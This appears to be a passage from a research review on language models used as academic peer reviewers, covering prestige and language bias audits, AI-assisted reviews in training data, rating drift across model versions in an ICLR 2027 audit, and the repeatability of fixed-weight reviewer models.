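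| Aspect | Δ, native minus non-native | Δ, anonymous minus named |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | −0.7 | −5.7 |
| Originality | +18.7 | −4.4 |
| Soundness | +3.8 | +2.8 |
| Substance | −3.7 | −0.6 |
| Replicability | less than 1 either way | +5.7 |
| Clarity | −13.3 | +5.8 |
| Comparison | +2.4 | +3.0 |

ReviewAdvisor favoured native authors on originality much more than human reviewers did. Human reviewers also significantly favoured native authors on clarity, but the model's gap there was smaller. On motivation and replicability, the model's disparity was about the same as theirs. Based on the group sizes, the 95% margin on these figures is roughly nine points at most, so only the differences on originality and clarity are distinguishable from chance.

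The gap on clarity is probably narrower because the model calls almost every paper well written, and so praises native and non-native authors about equally, not because it is fair. The larger gap on originality is harder to explain, though Yuan and colleagues suggest that the groups may work on different topics. A model that reads only the introduction might judge originality largely by topic.

Both the human reviewers and the model favoured named papers on every aspect. Since the model had no information about which papers were named, Yuan and colleagues suspect a real difference in quality, perhaps because many of the named papers had already been revised after an earlier rejection. The conferences accepted 78% of the named papers and 58% of the anonymous ones. But the model could also have inherited a bias without seeing any names. If reviewers were kinder to authors they recognised, the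 model could have learned to praise those authors' usual topics and phrasing.

### What would prove inheritance

To prove that a fine-tuned model inherited a bias from its training reviews, a study would need to show three things: the human reviews favour one group over another when the papers are equally good, the base model lacks this preference, and the fine-tuned model has it. The study could test the last two by changing only the suspected feature in the same papers and comparing each model's reviews.

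A further control would test whether fine-tuning merely brought out a bias from the model's original training. Researchers could fine-tune a second copy on reviews chosen so that both groups were treated equally. If the bias appeared only in the first copy, it must have come from the first copy's reviews.

ReviewAdvisor does not meet this standard, because Yuan and colleagues measured the human reviews and the trained model but not the model before training. Measuring that would have been difficult, because their starting version of BART had learned to summarise news articles and could not write a review. A non-exhaustive literature search found no later study that compared a reviewer model before and after training. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), a survey, states that language models inherit biases from their training data, but it supports this by citing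 work on language models in general.

### Three audits of prompted models

In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine prompted models review 252 ICLR 2025 papers, half of them accepted. Each prompt named one invented author and an institution. The institutions included eight highly ranked ones, such as MIT and Tsinghua University, and eight lower-ranked ones, such as the University of Lagos and Savannah State University. The researchers compared every rating a paper received under a highly ranked institution with every rating it received under a lower-ranked one.

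They recorded the rating each model stated and also a "soft" rating, which averages all possible ratings r by the probability P(r) that the model assigned to them:

soft rating = Σ r × P(r)

Suppose a model gives a paper from MIT a 10% chance of a rating of 5, a 60% chance of a 6 and a 30% chance of a 7. When the affiliation on the same paper is changed to the University of Lagos, the chances become 12%, 62% and 26%. The stated rating is 6 both times, but the soft rating, the average weighted by these chances, falls from 6.20 to 6.14.

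The table shows how often each group of institutions received the higher rating on accepted papers. The last two columns, calculated from the published figures, leave out ties.

| Model | Stated: strong / weak / tie (%) | Soft: strong / weak / tie (%) | Strong ahead, stated | Strong ahead, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3 / 1.5 / 94.2 | 68.6 / 26.6 / 4.8 | 74% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5 / 2.0 / 95.5 | 52.1 / 35.4 / 12.5 | 56% | 60% |
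| QwQ 32B | 22.7 / 9.8 / 67.5 | 49.8 / 29.6 / 20.5 | 70% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7 / 1.1 / 97.2 | 56.8 / 27.7 / 15.5 | 61% | 67% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3 / 6.2 / 78.5 | – | 71% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2 / 7.4 / 67.4 | – | 77% | – |

All nine models favoured the strong institutions. Macharla Vasu and colleagues describe the much higher soft win rates as a hidden bias that later training masks but may not remove. However, a difference of 0.01 in soft ratings counts as a win, just as a full point does, so soft ratings mainly break ties. When ties are excluded, the strong institutions' advantage was smaller in soft ratings than in stated ones for five of the seven models that had both. The soft ratings are therefore evidence that the preference is widespread, but not that it is larger than it appears in the stated ratings.

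Institutional prestige can still change decisions. With an acceptance threshold based on ICLR's acceptance rate, adding a weak institution to Gemini's prompt turned 17.5% of acceptances into rejections, while adding a strong one did the same to 10.3%. The difference of about seven points is the effect of prestige, the largest among the four models for which the researchers report such changes. The other reversals happened whichever kind of institution they added.

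Other signs of status also raised ratings. The models often preferred a senior researcher to an undergraduate, and an author with 100 leading publications to one with none. Gender effects were smaller and went in different directions. In one review, Gemini listed the University of Lagos as a minor concern because it suggested limited resources.

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested one prompted model, GPT-4o mini, on ten papers from the journal *PNAS*. They combined 40 author names with four real universities and repeated each combination 50 times per paper. Harvard was paired with Bridgewater State University, and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus. The universities in each pair are in the same state, so the comparison does not mix prestige with nationality. The audit by Macharla Vasu and colleagues does mix them, because its weaker institutions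 include several in Africa and its author names match the institution's country.

Affiliation with a less prestigious university lowered quality scores by 1.0% when the model acted as editor and by 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. It also raised how often the reviewer recommended rejection, from 6.7% to 7.2%, but Howell and colleagues describe the effects on rejection as mostly fragile. Gender and race had overall effects of at most 0.3%. One combined effect of gender and university prestige survived correction for multiple tests: the penalty for women relative to men in rejection recommendations was 1.6 points larger at the less prestigious universities.

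Showing any author's identity lowered the rejection rate by 1.7 points, which Howell and colleagues highlight as about a quarter of the average rate. This result is less certain than it looks, because only 500 of the 80,500 recommendations came from anonymous papers. If rejections were spread evenly over the ten papers, chance alone could move a rate based on 500 responses by about 2.4 points, or by less if a few papers attracted most of the rejections. In either case, the many repetitions make the averages for these ten papers precise but provide little evidence about other papers.

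In August 2026 a third audit, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), concluded instead that author identity did not influence the scores. Alharbi had two prompted models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review 165 ICLR 2026 papers without names, with prestigious institutions, and with invented institutions whose names suggested they were small. Average scores in that order were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 from Qwen, and 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08 from Pixtral.

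### Why the audits reach different conclusions

The three audits differ more in their conclusions than in their numbers. Macharla Vasu and colleagues report how often one group gets the higher rating but not the size of the gap, which can be estimated from their stated ratings. If every difference is one point, Gemini's average gap on accepted papers is (25.2 − 7.4)/100, or 0.18 points. The nine models' average is about 0.07.

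| Audit | Papers | Low-prestige institutions | Gap between high and low prestige |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macharla Vasu and colleagues | 252, ICLR 2025 | Real, in seven countries | Under 0.01 to 0.18 points out of 10 (estimated) |
| Howell and colleagues | 10, *PNAS* | Real, in the same states | 0.6% and 1.0% of the score |
| Alharbi | 165, ICLR 2026 | Invented | 0.05 and 0.06 points out of 10, or 0.7–0.8% of the score |

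The score difference that Alharbi reports as "no effect" is therefore about as large as the penalty that Howell and colleagues call systematic. Howell and colleagues could detect the penalty because they collected tens of thousands of scores for the same ten papers. Alharbi gives significance tests for the effect of author identity on finding errors, but only averages for its effect on scores.

Alharbi's models may also have varied their scores too little to reveal a bias. Without figures, their average scores stayed between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group of papers, while the human averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. A model that hardly distinguishes a clear rejection from a clear acceptance may not respond to an institution either. Using invented institutions could also weaken the effect, because a model has no learned associations with them.

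Other studies of prompted models found effects in the same direction. Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We There Yet?*, replaced the authors or affiliations on 500 papers with famous ones. The number of papers with a favourable rating rose from 184 to 204 with leading universities, 208 with leading companies and 206 with Turing Award winners. *When AI reviews science* (2026) reports that labelling the authors' institution as low-prestige lowered the ratings of 88% of the papers given that label. The average drop was more than four times the gain from a high-prestige label. Such labels may have a stronger effect than an institution's name because they state its prestige explicitly.

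### Comparison with human reviewers

Human reviewers also favour prestige in *single-blind* review, where they know who the authors are but the authors do not know who the reviewers are. According to *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026), Tomkins and colleagues (2017) found that such reviewers favour established authors and top institutions. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at an economics journal in which hiding the authors' identities reduced acceptance rates for authors from top institutions.

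Neither finding shows whether prompted models are more or less biased than people. None of the three audits gave human reviewers the same papers with the same name changes, which Howell and colleagues call the obvious next step. The human studies also measure preferences for real authors, whose reputation may be some guide to whether the work can be trusted. The audits change the name but keep the paper the same, so the name adds no information about its content.

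These audits also help to locate the source of any such bias in a trained reviewer. ICLR has hidden authors' names from its reviewers since 2018, and most trained reviewers learn from papers with the names removed, so their training reviews contain few direct examples of favouritism towards a named institution. The base model is a likelier source, because it already associates prestigious institutions with success. When Howell and colleagues asked another OpenAI model to invent CVs for their fictional authors, it gave those at prestigious universities more publications and citations, and gave them tenure more often. In reality, tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions.

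Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested nine models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the base model of OpenReviewer. Their results therefore provide a baseline for testing whether OpenReviewer inherited bias from human reviewers. Llama's stated ratings for accepted papers favoured strong institutions in 2.5% of comparisons and weak ones in 2.0%. Repeating the audit on OpenReviewer would show whether fine-tuning changed this. Either result would be informative because some of OpenReviewer's training papers carried authors' names.

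### What remains after removing the names

A model may still be able to guess who wrote a paper after the names are removed. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave models the titles and abstracts of papers published after the models were trained, with five experts as candidate authors for each. The models narrowed down the candidates more efficiently than humans did, even without clues from style or references. The experiment does not show that models use such guesses when they rate papers, and choosing among five candidates is much easier than identifying an author unaided. But GPT-4o mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten *PNAS* papers until Howell and colleagues changed the titles and abstracts.

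Writing style also remains a possible source of bias. In a 2025 study cited by *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, Lepp and Smith found that ICLR reviewers criticise writing more severely when the authors come from countries where English is less widely spoken. A model trained on these reviews could learn this pattern from the text alone. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested six AI reviewers on rewritten versions of 504 ICLR 2026 papers. Versions in a style associated with native speakers received almost the same scores as the others, but the AI reviewers criticised their presentation 2.4 percentage points less often and praised it 3.0 points more often. The effect is small, and commenting on unclear writing is part of a reviewer's job. It becomes a bias when reviewers mark down writing that is clear but unusual.

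Models may also prefer papers written by models. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found in simulations that AI reviewers based on several models scored AI-written papers higher than human-written ones. In a study of real submissions, *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), Sharma, Joachims and Dean found that prompted GPT-4o rated ICLR 2025 papers 2.2 points above their human ratings if they showed signs of AI assistance and 1.6 points above if they did not. Among accepted papers, the gaps were almost equal, at 0.67 and 0.71. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model was lenient towards weak papers, which more often contained AI-written text, and did not prefer such text in itself. Their result does not contradict *LLM-REVal*, because they studied papers written partly with AI, while *LLM-REVal* used papers written entirely by it.

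### When a preference for longer papers is a bias

A paper's length remains visible when its authors are anonymous. Ye and colleagues divided 1,000 papers into six groups by length and ran them through three systems built on prompted models. Longer papers were generally more likely to get favourable ratings, most clearly in two of the systems. In economics, *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025) found that prompted models' ratings rose with length up to about 23,000 words and then fell.

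A model's preference for longer papers tracks quality only if the extra pages hold more evidence. Because length predicts acceptance, a model that favours long papers will agree with reviewers more often even if they don't. Ye and colleagues did not compare papers of similar quality, so their result does not establish a bias. A better test would check whether length still predicts the model's rating among papers with the same human ratings. This would miss a preference that the human reviewers share, so researchers would also need to test whether lengthening a paper without adding evidence raises the model's rating.

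When Ye and colleagues gave the three systems only the title, abstract and introduction, average ratings were only 0.05 to 0.23 points lower than for the whole paper. Length alone therefore seems to have a limited effect on ratings, but the systems also made little use of the methods and results.

In the economics study, the model Gemma responded more usefully to additional text. With 1% of a paper or less, it rated papers from all levels of journal about the same, around 3.0. With half of the text or more, its average rating rose to 3.5–4.0, and papers from better journals scored higher. The average might have risen simply because the text was longer. The growing difference between journals suggests that Gemma also used relevant information in the text, although it might have recognised some of the published papers.

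### Reviews written with AI

Newer fine-tuned reviewer models can also inherit habits from other language models, because some of the "human" reviews in their training data are partly or wholly AI-written. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ran the detector GPTZero on all 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024, and it flagged 4,887 (17.4%). It had also flagged 1.7% of reviews written before ChatGPT existed. Subtracting this false-positive rate leaves 15.8%, which is a lower bound because the detector also misses some AI-assisted reviews.

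Sharma and colleagues instead estimated the proportion of AI-generated text from word frequencies, and counted a review as AI-assisted if that proportion exceeded 15%. By this measure, 26.65% of ICLR 2025 reviews were AI-assisted, almost double the figure a year earlier. The 21% flagged at ICLR 2026 came from another detector, so it is not evidence of a decline.

Russo Latona and colleagues found that AI-assisted reviews scored papers 0.14 points higher on average than human reviews of the same papers. Sharma and colleagues found a gap of 0.4–0.5 points for weak papers and almost none for strong ones. Reviews written entirely by GPT-4o gave nearly all papers ratings between 6 and 7, regardless of quality. Reviewers who use AI evidently correct much of this, or use AI only to write up their own opinions.

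Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, applied an improved version of ReviewAdvisor's aspect labels to ICLR and NeurIPS reviews. AI-assisted reviews devoted a larger share of their text to summarising the paper, and a smaller share to its originality, than other reviews did. A model trained on AI-assisted reviews could learn the same emphasis.

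The share of AI-assisted reviews in the training data depends on the years covered. CycleReviewer was trained only on ICLR 2024 data, so about one in six of its training reviews was probably AI-assisted. DeepReviewer's data are mostly from 2025, and applying each year's estimate to its papers from that year gives a share of about 23%, assuming that its papers are typical. OpenReviewer's filter for confident reviewers would have removed few AI-assisted reviews. Among papers that showed no signs of AI assistance themselves, Sharma and colleagues found almost the same average confidence in AI-assisted reviews (3.61) as in other reviews (3.66).

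The effect on ratings should be small. If 15.8% of reviews are 0.14 points too generous, the average training rating rises by about 0.02 points. The effect on wording could be larger, since ReviewAdvisor repeated one sentence in almost all its reviews, though it appeared in only about a tenth of the training data. Newer models that choose words with some randomness may exaggerate such patterns less.

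Training on decisions does not fully avoid the problem. Sharma and colleagues detected AI assistance in up to 49% of ICLR 2025 meta-reviews. Papers with such a meta-review had about 24% higher odds of acceptance than others with similar ratings. This is a correlation, and area chairs may use AI more often when writing up acceptances.

AI-written reviews also make agreement scores harder to interpret. If a reviewer used GPT-4o to write a review, a review generated by prompting GPT-4o may agree with it because the same model wrote both. Researchers could measure this by calculating agreement separately for reviews flagged as AI-written and unflagged reviews of the same papers. For fine-tuned review models, they could train one copy on all the reviews and another on an equal number of unflagged ones, then compare their ratings and wording.

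## The ICLR 2027 audit: the same papers scored by twenty models

An agreement score describes one version of one model. If the next version rates the same papers differently, the old score and any acceptance threshold based on it no longer apply. Guo tested this in November 2026 by having twenty prompted models review the same submissions to ICLR 2027. In the two product lines Guo examined most closely, about half of the papers went from accept to reject when a later version replaced an earlier one.

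### Reviews written before the decisions

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between February and November 2026. Guo ran them without web access from 8 to 15 November, after ICLR had published its first human reviews but before it had decided on any paper, so no model could have had access to the outcomes.

The main sample has 24 submissions, eight each with low, middling and high human ratings. Guo repeated the main comparisons on a second batch and then on submissions drawn at random. All the submissions have three human reviews and a public copy on arXiv. Submissions with an arXiv copy had somewhat higher ratings than those without one.

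Each model read the main text without the authors' names, filled in ICLR's review form and gave a rating: 1 for clear rejection, 2 for weak rejection, 3 for weak acceptance or 4 for clear acceptance. It then estimated the paper's percentile among all submissions, from 0 for the weakest to 100 for the strongest. The *accept share* is the fraction of a model's ratings that are 3 or 4.

Guo preregistered several tests, with timestamps in the Bitcoin blockchain. Some need ICLR's decisions, due on 16 December 2026. Guo has already reported the results of the others, which compare the models with each other or with the human ratings.

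### Nearly every rating is a 2 or a 3

The twenty models gave a score of 2 or 3 in 473 of their 475 reviews of the main sample, while human reviewers did so in 60 of 72. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gave a 2 to 23 of the 24 papers.

Such ratings can look accurate. Of the 125,031 initial human ratings at ICLR 2027, 18.9% were a 1, 57.5% a 2, 22.1% a 3 and 1.5% a 4. Always answering 2 would match 57.5% of them exactly, with a mean absolute error of

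0.189 + 0.221 + 2 × 0.015 = 0.44 points

without distinguishing between any papers. The two GPT models' ratings were hardly more informative. On decided papers from ICLR 2026, they separated accepted from rejected papers with an AUC of 0.49 and 0.51, which is no better than guessing. Their percentiles for the same papers reached 0.66 and 0.72, so the models had picked up differences that their ratings did not express. The problem does not affect all models equally. Gemini 4 Argon reached 0.84 with its ratings and 0.92 with its percentiles.

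The models also gave low ratings to award-winning papers. Guo had them review papers that had won awards at major conferences, leaving out any that a model recognised. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 1 or a 2 to 16 of 20 papers, GPT-6 Astra to 18 of 20, and Claude Opus 5.5 to 7 of 12.

### Running the same model twice

When Guo ran the same model twice on the main sample, zero to five papers switched between accept and reject. The table's last column, calculated from Guo's counts, shows how many switches to expect if a model accepted the same number of papers at random each time.

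| Model | Accepted in first run | Changed sides | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18 of 22 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 24 | 1 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 of 24 | 5 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 2 of 24 | 3 | 3.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each | 1 of 24 | 0 | 1.9 |

The Opus models were far more consistent than chance, but Gemini 4 Hydrogen was not. It accepted two papers in the first run and one different paper in the second. Few of its decisions changed between runs, mainly because it accepted so few papers.

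Scores vary more between runs on finer scales. Hatzel and colleagues ran four open-weight models three times each on papers from the ACL's review system. The scores differed between runs for 40.5% of papers, and by more than half a point on the five-point scale for 22.1%. The models' average error barely changed from run to run, so a stable average is weak evidence that a single review is reliable. In *Style over Substance?*, the ratings from ten repeated reviews of the same paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

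Averaging several reviews reduces this noise. *APRES* (2026) simulated committees of AI reviewers and ran them twice. Two committees based on the same model disagreed less often than the human committees at NeurIPS. Agreement was weaker between models from different families, and in some cases worse than a random baseline.

### Replacing one version with another

Changing the version had a much larger effect than repeating a run, and all of the changes went in the same direction.

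| Versions | Sample | Papers | Accept to reject | Reject to accept | Change in accept share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | Main | 22 | 15 | 0 | −68 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | Second batch | 57 | 25 | 0 | −44 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | Random | 183 | 95 | 0 | −52 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash to 4 Hydrogen | Main | 24 | 17 | 0 | −71 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash to 4 Hydrogen | Second batch | 60 | 33 | 0 | −55 points |
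| Gemini 3.8 Flash to 4 Hydrogen | Random | 60 | 32 | 0 | −53 points |

The random samples are the strongest evidence, because Guo preregistered that test and required a fall of at least 25 points. The accept share fell from 62% to 10% for Opus (95% interval for the fall: 45 to 58 points) and from 68% to 15% for Gemini (40 to 65 points). Human reviewers gave a 3 or a 4 in about 24% of all initial reviews, so the earlier versions were much more generous than human reviewers and the later ones were harsher.

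Newer versions are not always harsher. Across five successive Opus versions, the accept share on the main sample was 82%, 46%, 54%, 17% and 12%. No OpenAI model accepted more than 29%, and GPT-6 Sol accepted slightly more papers than its predecessor. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared three pairs of open-weight models that scored machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, so its average was a poor measure of how it judged them.

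Models from different developers also differ widely in severity. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) had twelve prompted models rate the same ICLR papers. For 2025, Llama-3.3-70B's ratings were 1.81 points above the human average and GPT-5.4's were 0.54 below it, a difference of 2.35 points on a ten-point scale.

Guo tried to close the gap between the Opus versions by changing the prompt. The original prompt included a reminder that most submissions are not accepted. Replacing this with an instruction to give roughly the top 30% of submissions a 3 or a 4 left Opus 5.5 at 12% and raised Opus 4.6 to 92%. Each model was given only one paper at a time, so it could not directly check whether a paper was in the top 30%. A much shorter system prompt reduced the gap to 43 points, still far more than the difference between two runs.

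### Why the order can survive when the verdicts change

The percentiles that Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 gave the 57 papers in the second batch had a rank correlation of 0.73, but the shares of papers the two models accepted differed by 44 percentage points. In an invented example, two versions of a model give these percentiles to six papers, and a conference accepts every paper above 60.

| Paper | Earlier version | Verdict | Later version | Verdict |
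|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | accept | 55 | reject |
| B | 74 | accept | 58 | reject |
| C | 69 | accept | 49 | reject |
| D | 63 | accept | 45 | reject |
| E | 57 | reject | 38 | reject |
| F | 40 | reject | 22 | reject |

The two versions rank the papers almost identically, with a correlation of 0.94, but the earlier one accepts four papers and the later one accepts none. If the conference instead accepted the top two papers, it would choose papers A and B with either version.

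The Gemini models resemble this example. Each gave a 3 only to papers it placed above about the 60th percentile, but the median percentile assigned in the main sample fell from 75 to 56.5 across versions. In the Opus line, the median fell from 55 to 45, while the cut-off for a 3 rose from about 42 to 52. These "percentiles" are therefore scores on each model's own scale, and the same number from two versions can mean different things.

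The correlation of 0.73 should be compared with the correlation between two runs of the same model, which was 0.94 for Opus 4.6 and 0.87 for Opus 5.5 on the main sample. Allowing for that much noise, the versions' underlying rankings would correlate at about

0.73 / √(0.94 × 0.87) = 0.81

so the two versions probably differ somewhat in which papers they prefer. Other pairs differed more. Flash and Hydrogen correlated at 0.77 on 60 papers but only 0.44 on the main sample, and two versions of GPT Luna at 0.10.

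Setting a new cut-off for each version solves part of the problem. When Guo accepted the top 30% of papers by each version's own percentiles, the Opus versions agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, up from 32 with the original ratings, and the Gemini versions agreed on 50 of 60, up from 27. However, more than a quarter of the papers in one version's top 30% were still missing from the other's, and the new cut-offs did not measurably improve agreement with the human ratings.

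Zhang and Yang recommend checking a new model on a fixed set of examples before using its scores, which takes about 200 calls. If the scores have shifted up or down but the order is the same, a new threshold is enough. If the order has changed, users need to score the old items again with the new model. If the new model gives nearly every example the same score, as Mistral-Small 3.2 did, they should not use it for scoring.

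### Swapping the critiques

A later version could be harsher because it writes more damaging criticism or because it gives a lower rating for the same criticism. Guo distinguished between these explanations by having each version rate the other's critiques.

Guo removed every score and every sentence about acceptance or rejection from the reviews that Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had written of the same 79 papers. Each model then rated both stripped reviews in a new session, without seeing the paper. The table shows the resulting accept shares. The 50% figure pools Guo's two batches.

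| Critique written by | Rated by Opus 4.6 | Rated by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 28% | 50% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | 7% |

Replacing the earlier version's critique with the later one's (down the columns) lowered the accept share by 28 points when Opus 4.6 did the rating and by about 43 when Opus 5.5 did, an average of 35. On the same critique (across the rows), Opus 5.5 was more lenient than Opus 4.6 by an average of 14 points.

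The full reviews had accept shares of 65% and 14%. Opus 4.6 had thus been much more generous in its own reviews (65%) than when it rated the criticism in them without the paper (28%). For Opus 5.5 the difference was only 7 points. Guo calls the change in this difference, from 37 to 7, the verdict term. The three parts add up to the whole gap:

−35 (critique) + 14 (scorer) − 30 (verdict) = −51 points

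The written criticism therefore accounts for about as much of the change as the final verdict does, and the more lenient scoring offsets part of both. The critique term was the same when GPT-6.1 Sol rated the critiques, so it does not depend on a model scoring its own writing. It shrank to −24 points when another model rewrote the critiques in neutral language and kept every technical point, so most of the effect comes from the technical points rather than harsh wording. In the rewritten critiques, the median number of weaknesses per paper was 27 for Opus 5.5 and 12 for Opus 4.6.

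The split changes when the scorer can also read the paper. Guo tested this on the 22 Opus papers in the main sample and on two GPT models.

| Versions | What the scorer saw | Total change | Critique | Scorer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | Critique | −68 | −47 | +17 | −39 |
| Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | Critique and paper | −68 | −36 | −14 | −18 |
| GPT-6 Sol to 6.1 Sol | Critique | −25 | −4 | 0 | −21 |
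| GPT-6 Sol to 6.1 Sol | Critique and paper | −25 | −21 | −12 | +9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash to 4 Hydrogen | Critique | −71 | −51 | +1 | −21 |

When Opus 5.5 was given the paper, it became the harsher scorer and the verdict term halved. Part of that term had evidently come from merits of the paper that the critique did not convey. Without the paper, both GPT versions rejected nearly every critique, whoever had written it, which left little room for a difference and kept the critique term small. The term was much larger when they were given the paper.

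The Opus critique term stayed large in every version of the experiment, so a substantial part of that change lies in what the later model writes. The experiment does not show that the criticism caused the low rating. A model may already be likely to reject a paper while reading it, and may list more weaknesses as a result. Swapping finished critiques cannot rule this out.

### The comparison with a third human reviewer

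Guo also compared the models' rankings with those of human reviewers. To make the comparison fair, Guo picked one of each paper's three reviewers at random and averaged the other two ratings. Guo then measured how well the single reviewer's rating and the model's percentile each correlated with that average across papers.

| Model | Papers | Model's correlation | Single reviewer's correlation | Difference (95% interval) |
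|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.21 (−0.01 to 0.42) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 119 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.37) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 119 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.36) |

All three models did better than the single reviewer, but the interval for each difference includes zero. The three comparisons use mostly the same papers and human ratings, so they are not independent confirmations. Percentiles are much finer than a four-point rating, which could have favoured the models. When Guo grouped the percentiles into four levels, the differences stayed about the same, and the interval for Opus 5.5 just excluded zero (0.02 to 0.42).

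A single reviewer is also a low bar. If two reviewers correlate at only about 0.15, as Guo's figures for the whole conference imply, someone who knew exactly what reviewers think on average would correlate with the mean of two of them at

√(2 × 0.15 / 1.15) = 0.51

By that standard, a correlation of 0.44 would be close to the best possible, though the true value could be much lower. Some of the human reviews may also be AI-assisted, which could raise the models' agreement with them.

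In a registered test on 1,000 random submissions, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also scored papers first posted from July 2026 onwards about five percentile points higher than older papers with the same average human rating. The models may favour recent topics or a recent writing style, but the test does not separate these explanations.

Guo will use ICLR's decisions for a larger test, comparing how well the models' percentiles and a single reviewer's initial score predict acceptance. The two will count as comparable if their AUCs are within 0.05. The reviewer will have an advantage because the human scores also influence the decisions.

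### How much AI reviews resemble each other

Averaging several AI reviewers to improve on a single one works best when their errors differ. Baumann and colleagues used prompted agents based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to review 60 ICLR 2026 papers. They turned each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, and measured how similar the embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum.

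| Reviews compared | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper, full reviews | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Same paper, weaknesses and questions only | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Different papers, full reviews | 0.47 | 0.65 (GPT), 0.55 (Claude) |

The AI reviews were more alike than the human reviews in every comparison. For reviews of the same paper, the gap was wider when only the criticisms were compared. On papers from Nature journals, AI reviewers also overlap more than human reviewers in the points they raise. Some of the similarity comes from stock questions. Claude's reviews used the phrase "how does the method handle" for 21.7% of the papers.

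The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, since both models used the same prompt. The difference was much smaller in the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026. Reviews that a detector classed as fully AI-generated had an average similarity of 0.486 across different papers, compared with 0.467 for the others. Reviews with similar embeddings may also reach different judgements.

The scores give more direct evidence. On the 60 papers, GPT's and Claude's scores correlated at 0.49 with each other, but AI scores correlated at only 0.15 with human ones. If each AI reviewer has a correlation v with a human rating and the AI reviewers correlate at r with each other, the average of k of them has a correlation of

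v√(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

For v = 0.15 and r = 0.49, a second AI reviewer raises the correlation from 0.15 to 0.17, and adding more can't raise it above 0.21. Human reviewers of the same papers correlated at only 0.14 with each other, so averaging their scores could in principle raise the correlation from 0.14 for one reviewer to a limit of 0.37 for many. Agreement among several AI reviewers is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people, although both limits are rough because they come from 60 papers.

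Baumann and colleagues also compared how well AI and human review scores predicted ICLR's decisions. On 8,015 papers with at least one AI review and one human review, the averaged AI scores had an AUC of 0.710, against 0.822 for the averaged human scores. They present the lower AUC as a practical consequence of AI reviewers' uniformity, but the comparison cannot establish that uniformity caused it.

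Both kinds of score came from reviews submitted to the conference, so both helped determine the decisions. A person who submitted an AI-written review may also have chosen the rating themselves. The AUC of 0.710 therefore does not measure how well a model judges papers on its own.

Most papers also had more human reviews than AI-generated ones, so the human averages were less noisy and had more influence on the decision. Among the 1,850 papers with at least two of each kind, the AUCs were 0.751 and 0.798. The gap shrank from 0.112 to 0.047, which suggests that the number of reviews explains much of it.

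### Trained reviewers with fixed weights

A company can replace a prompted model at any time, but users can avoid version drift by keeping a copy of a trained reviewer whose weights are public. The best repeat-run data come from Yang and Wang, who tested two PaperScorer text models with 3 billion parameters. Scoring ten papers twice on the same processor gave identical results. Switching to a different type of processor changed scores by an average of 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the correlation between the two sets was above 0.998.

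Even with fixed weights, a model's scores could shift. When Yang and Wang changed the numerical precision of the calculations from 16 to 32 bits, the arXiv-trained model's average acceptance score for ICLR papers fell from 0.573 to 0.409, below the usual threshold of 0.5, although the two rankings correlated at 0.983. Guo found the same combination of similar rankings and different verdicts between Opus versions, but here a software setting produced it in a trained reviewer. The ICLR-trained model's average fell much less, from 0.499 to 0.477, but its ranking changed more, with a correlation of 0.909.

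The prompt has to stay fixed too. Giving the ICLR-trained model the other model's instructions hardly changed its ranking of papers (the correlation was 0.986), but a change of prompt can have a much larger effect on the level of scores from prompted models with fixed weights. In *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) had Qwen3-30B-A3B rate 1,500 ICLR 2024 papers. Its root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) was 3.06 points without reviewer guidelines, 2.07 with the NeurIPS guidelines, and 3.08 when the researchers rewrote the NeurIPS guidelines as short instructions.

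PaperScorer is an easy case for repeatability because it doesn't write a review. Trained models that write reviews usually choose words with some randomness, so their ratings can vary between runs. A non-exhaustive literature search found no repeat-run data for OpenReviewer, CycleReviewer or DeepReviewer. The closest evidence is a test by Żurawicki and colleagues, in which OpenReviewer's ratings under two differently worded prompts agreed little better than chance.

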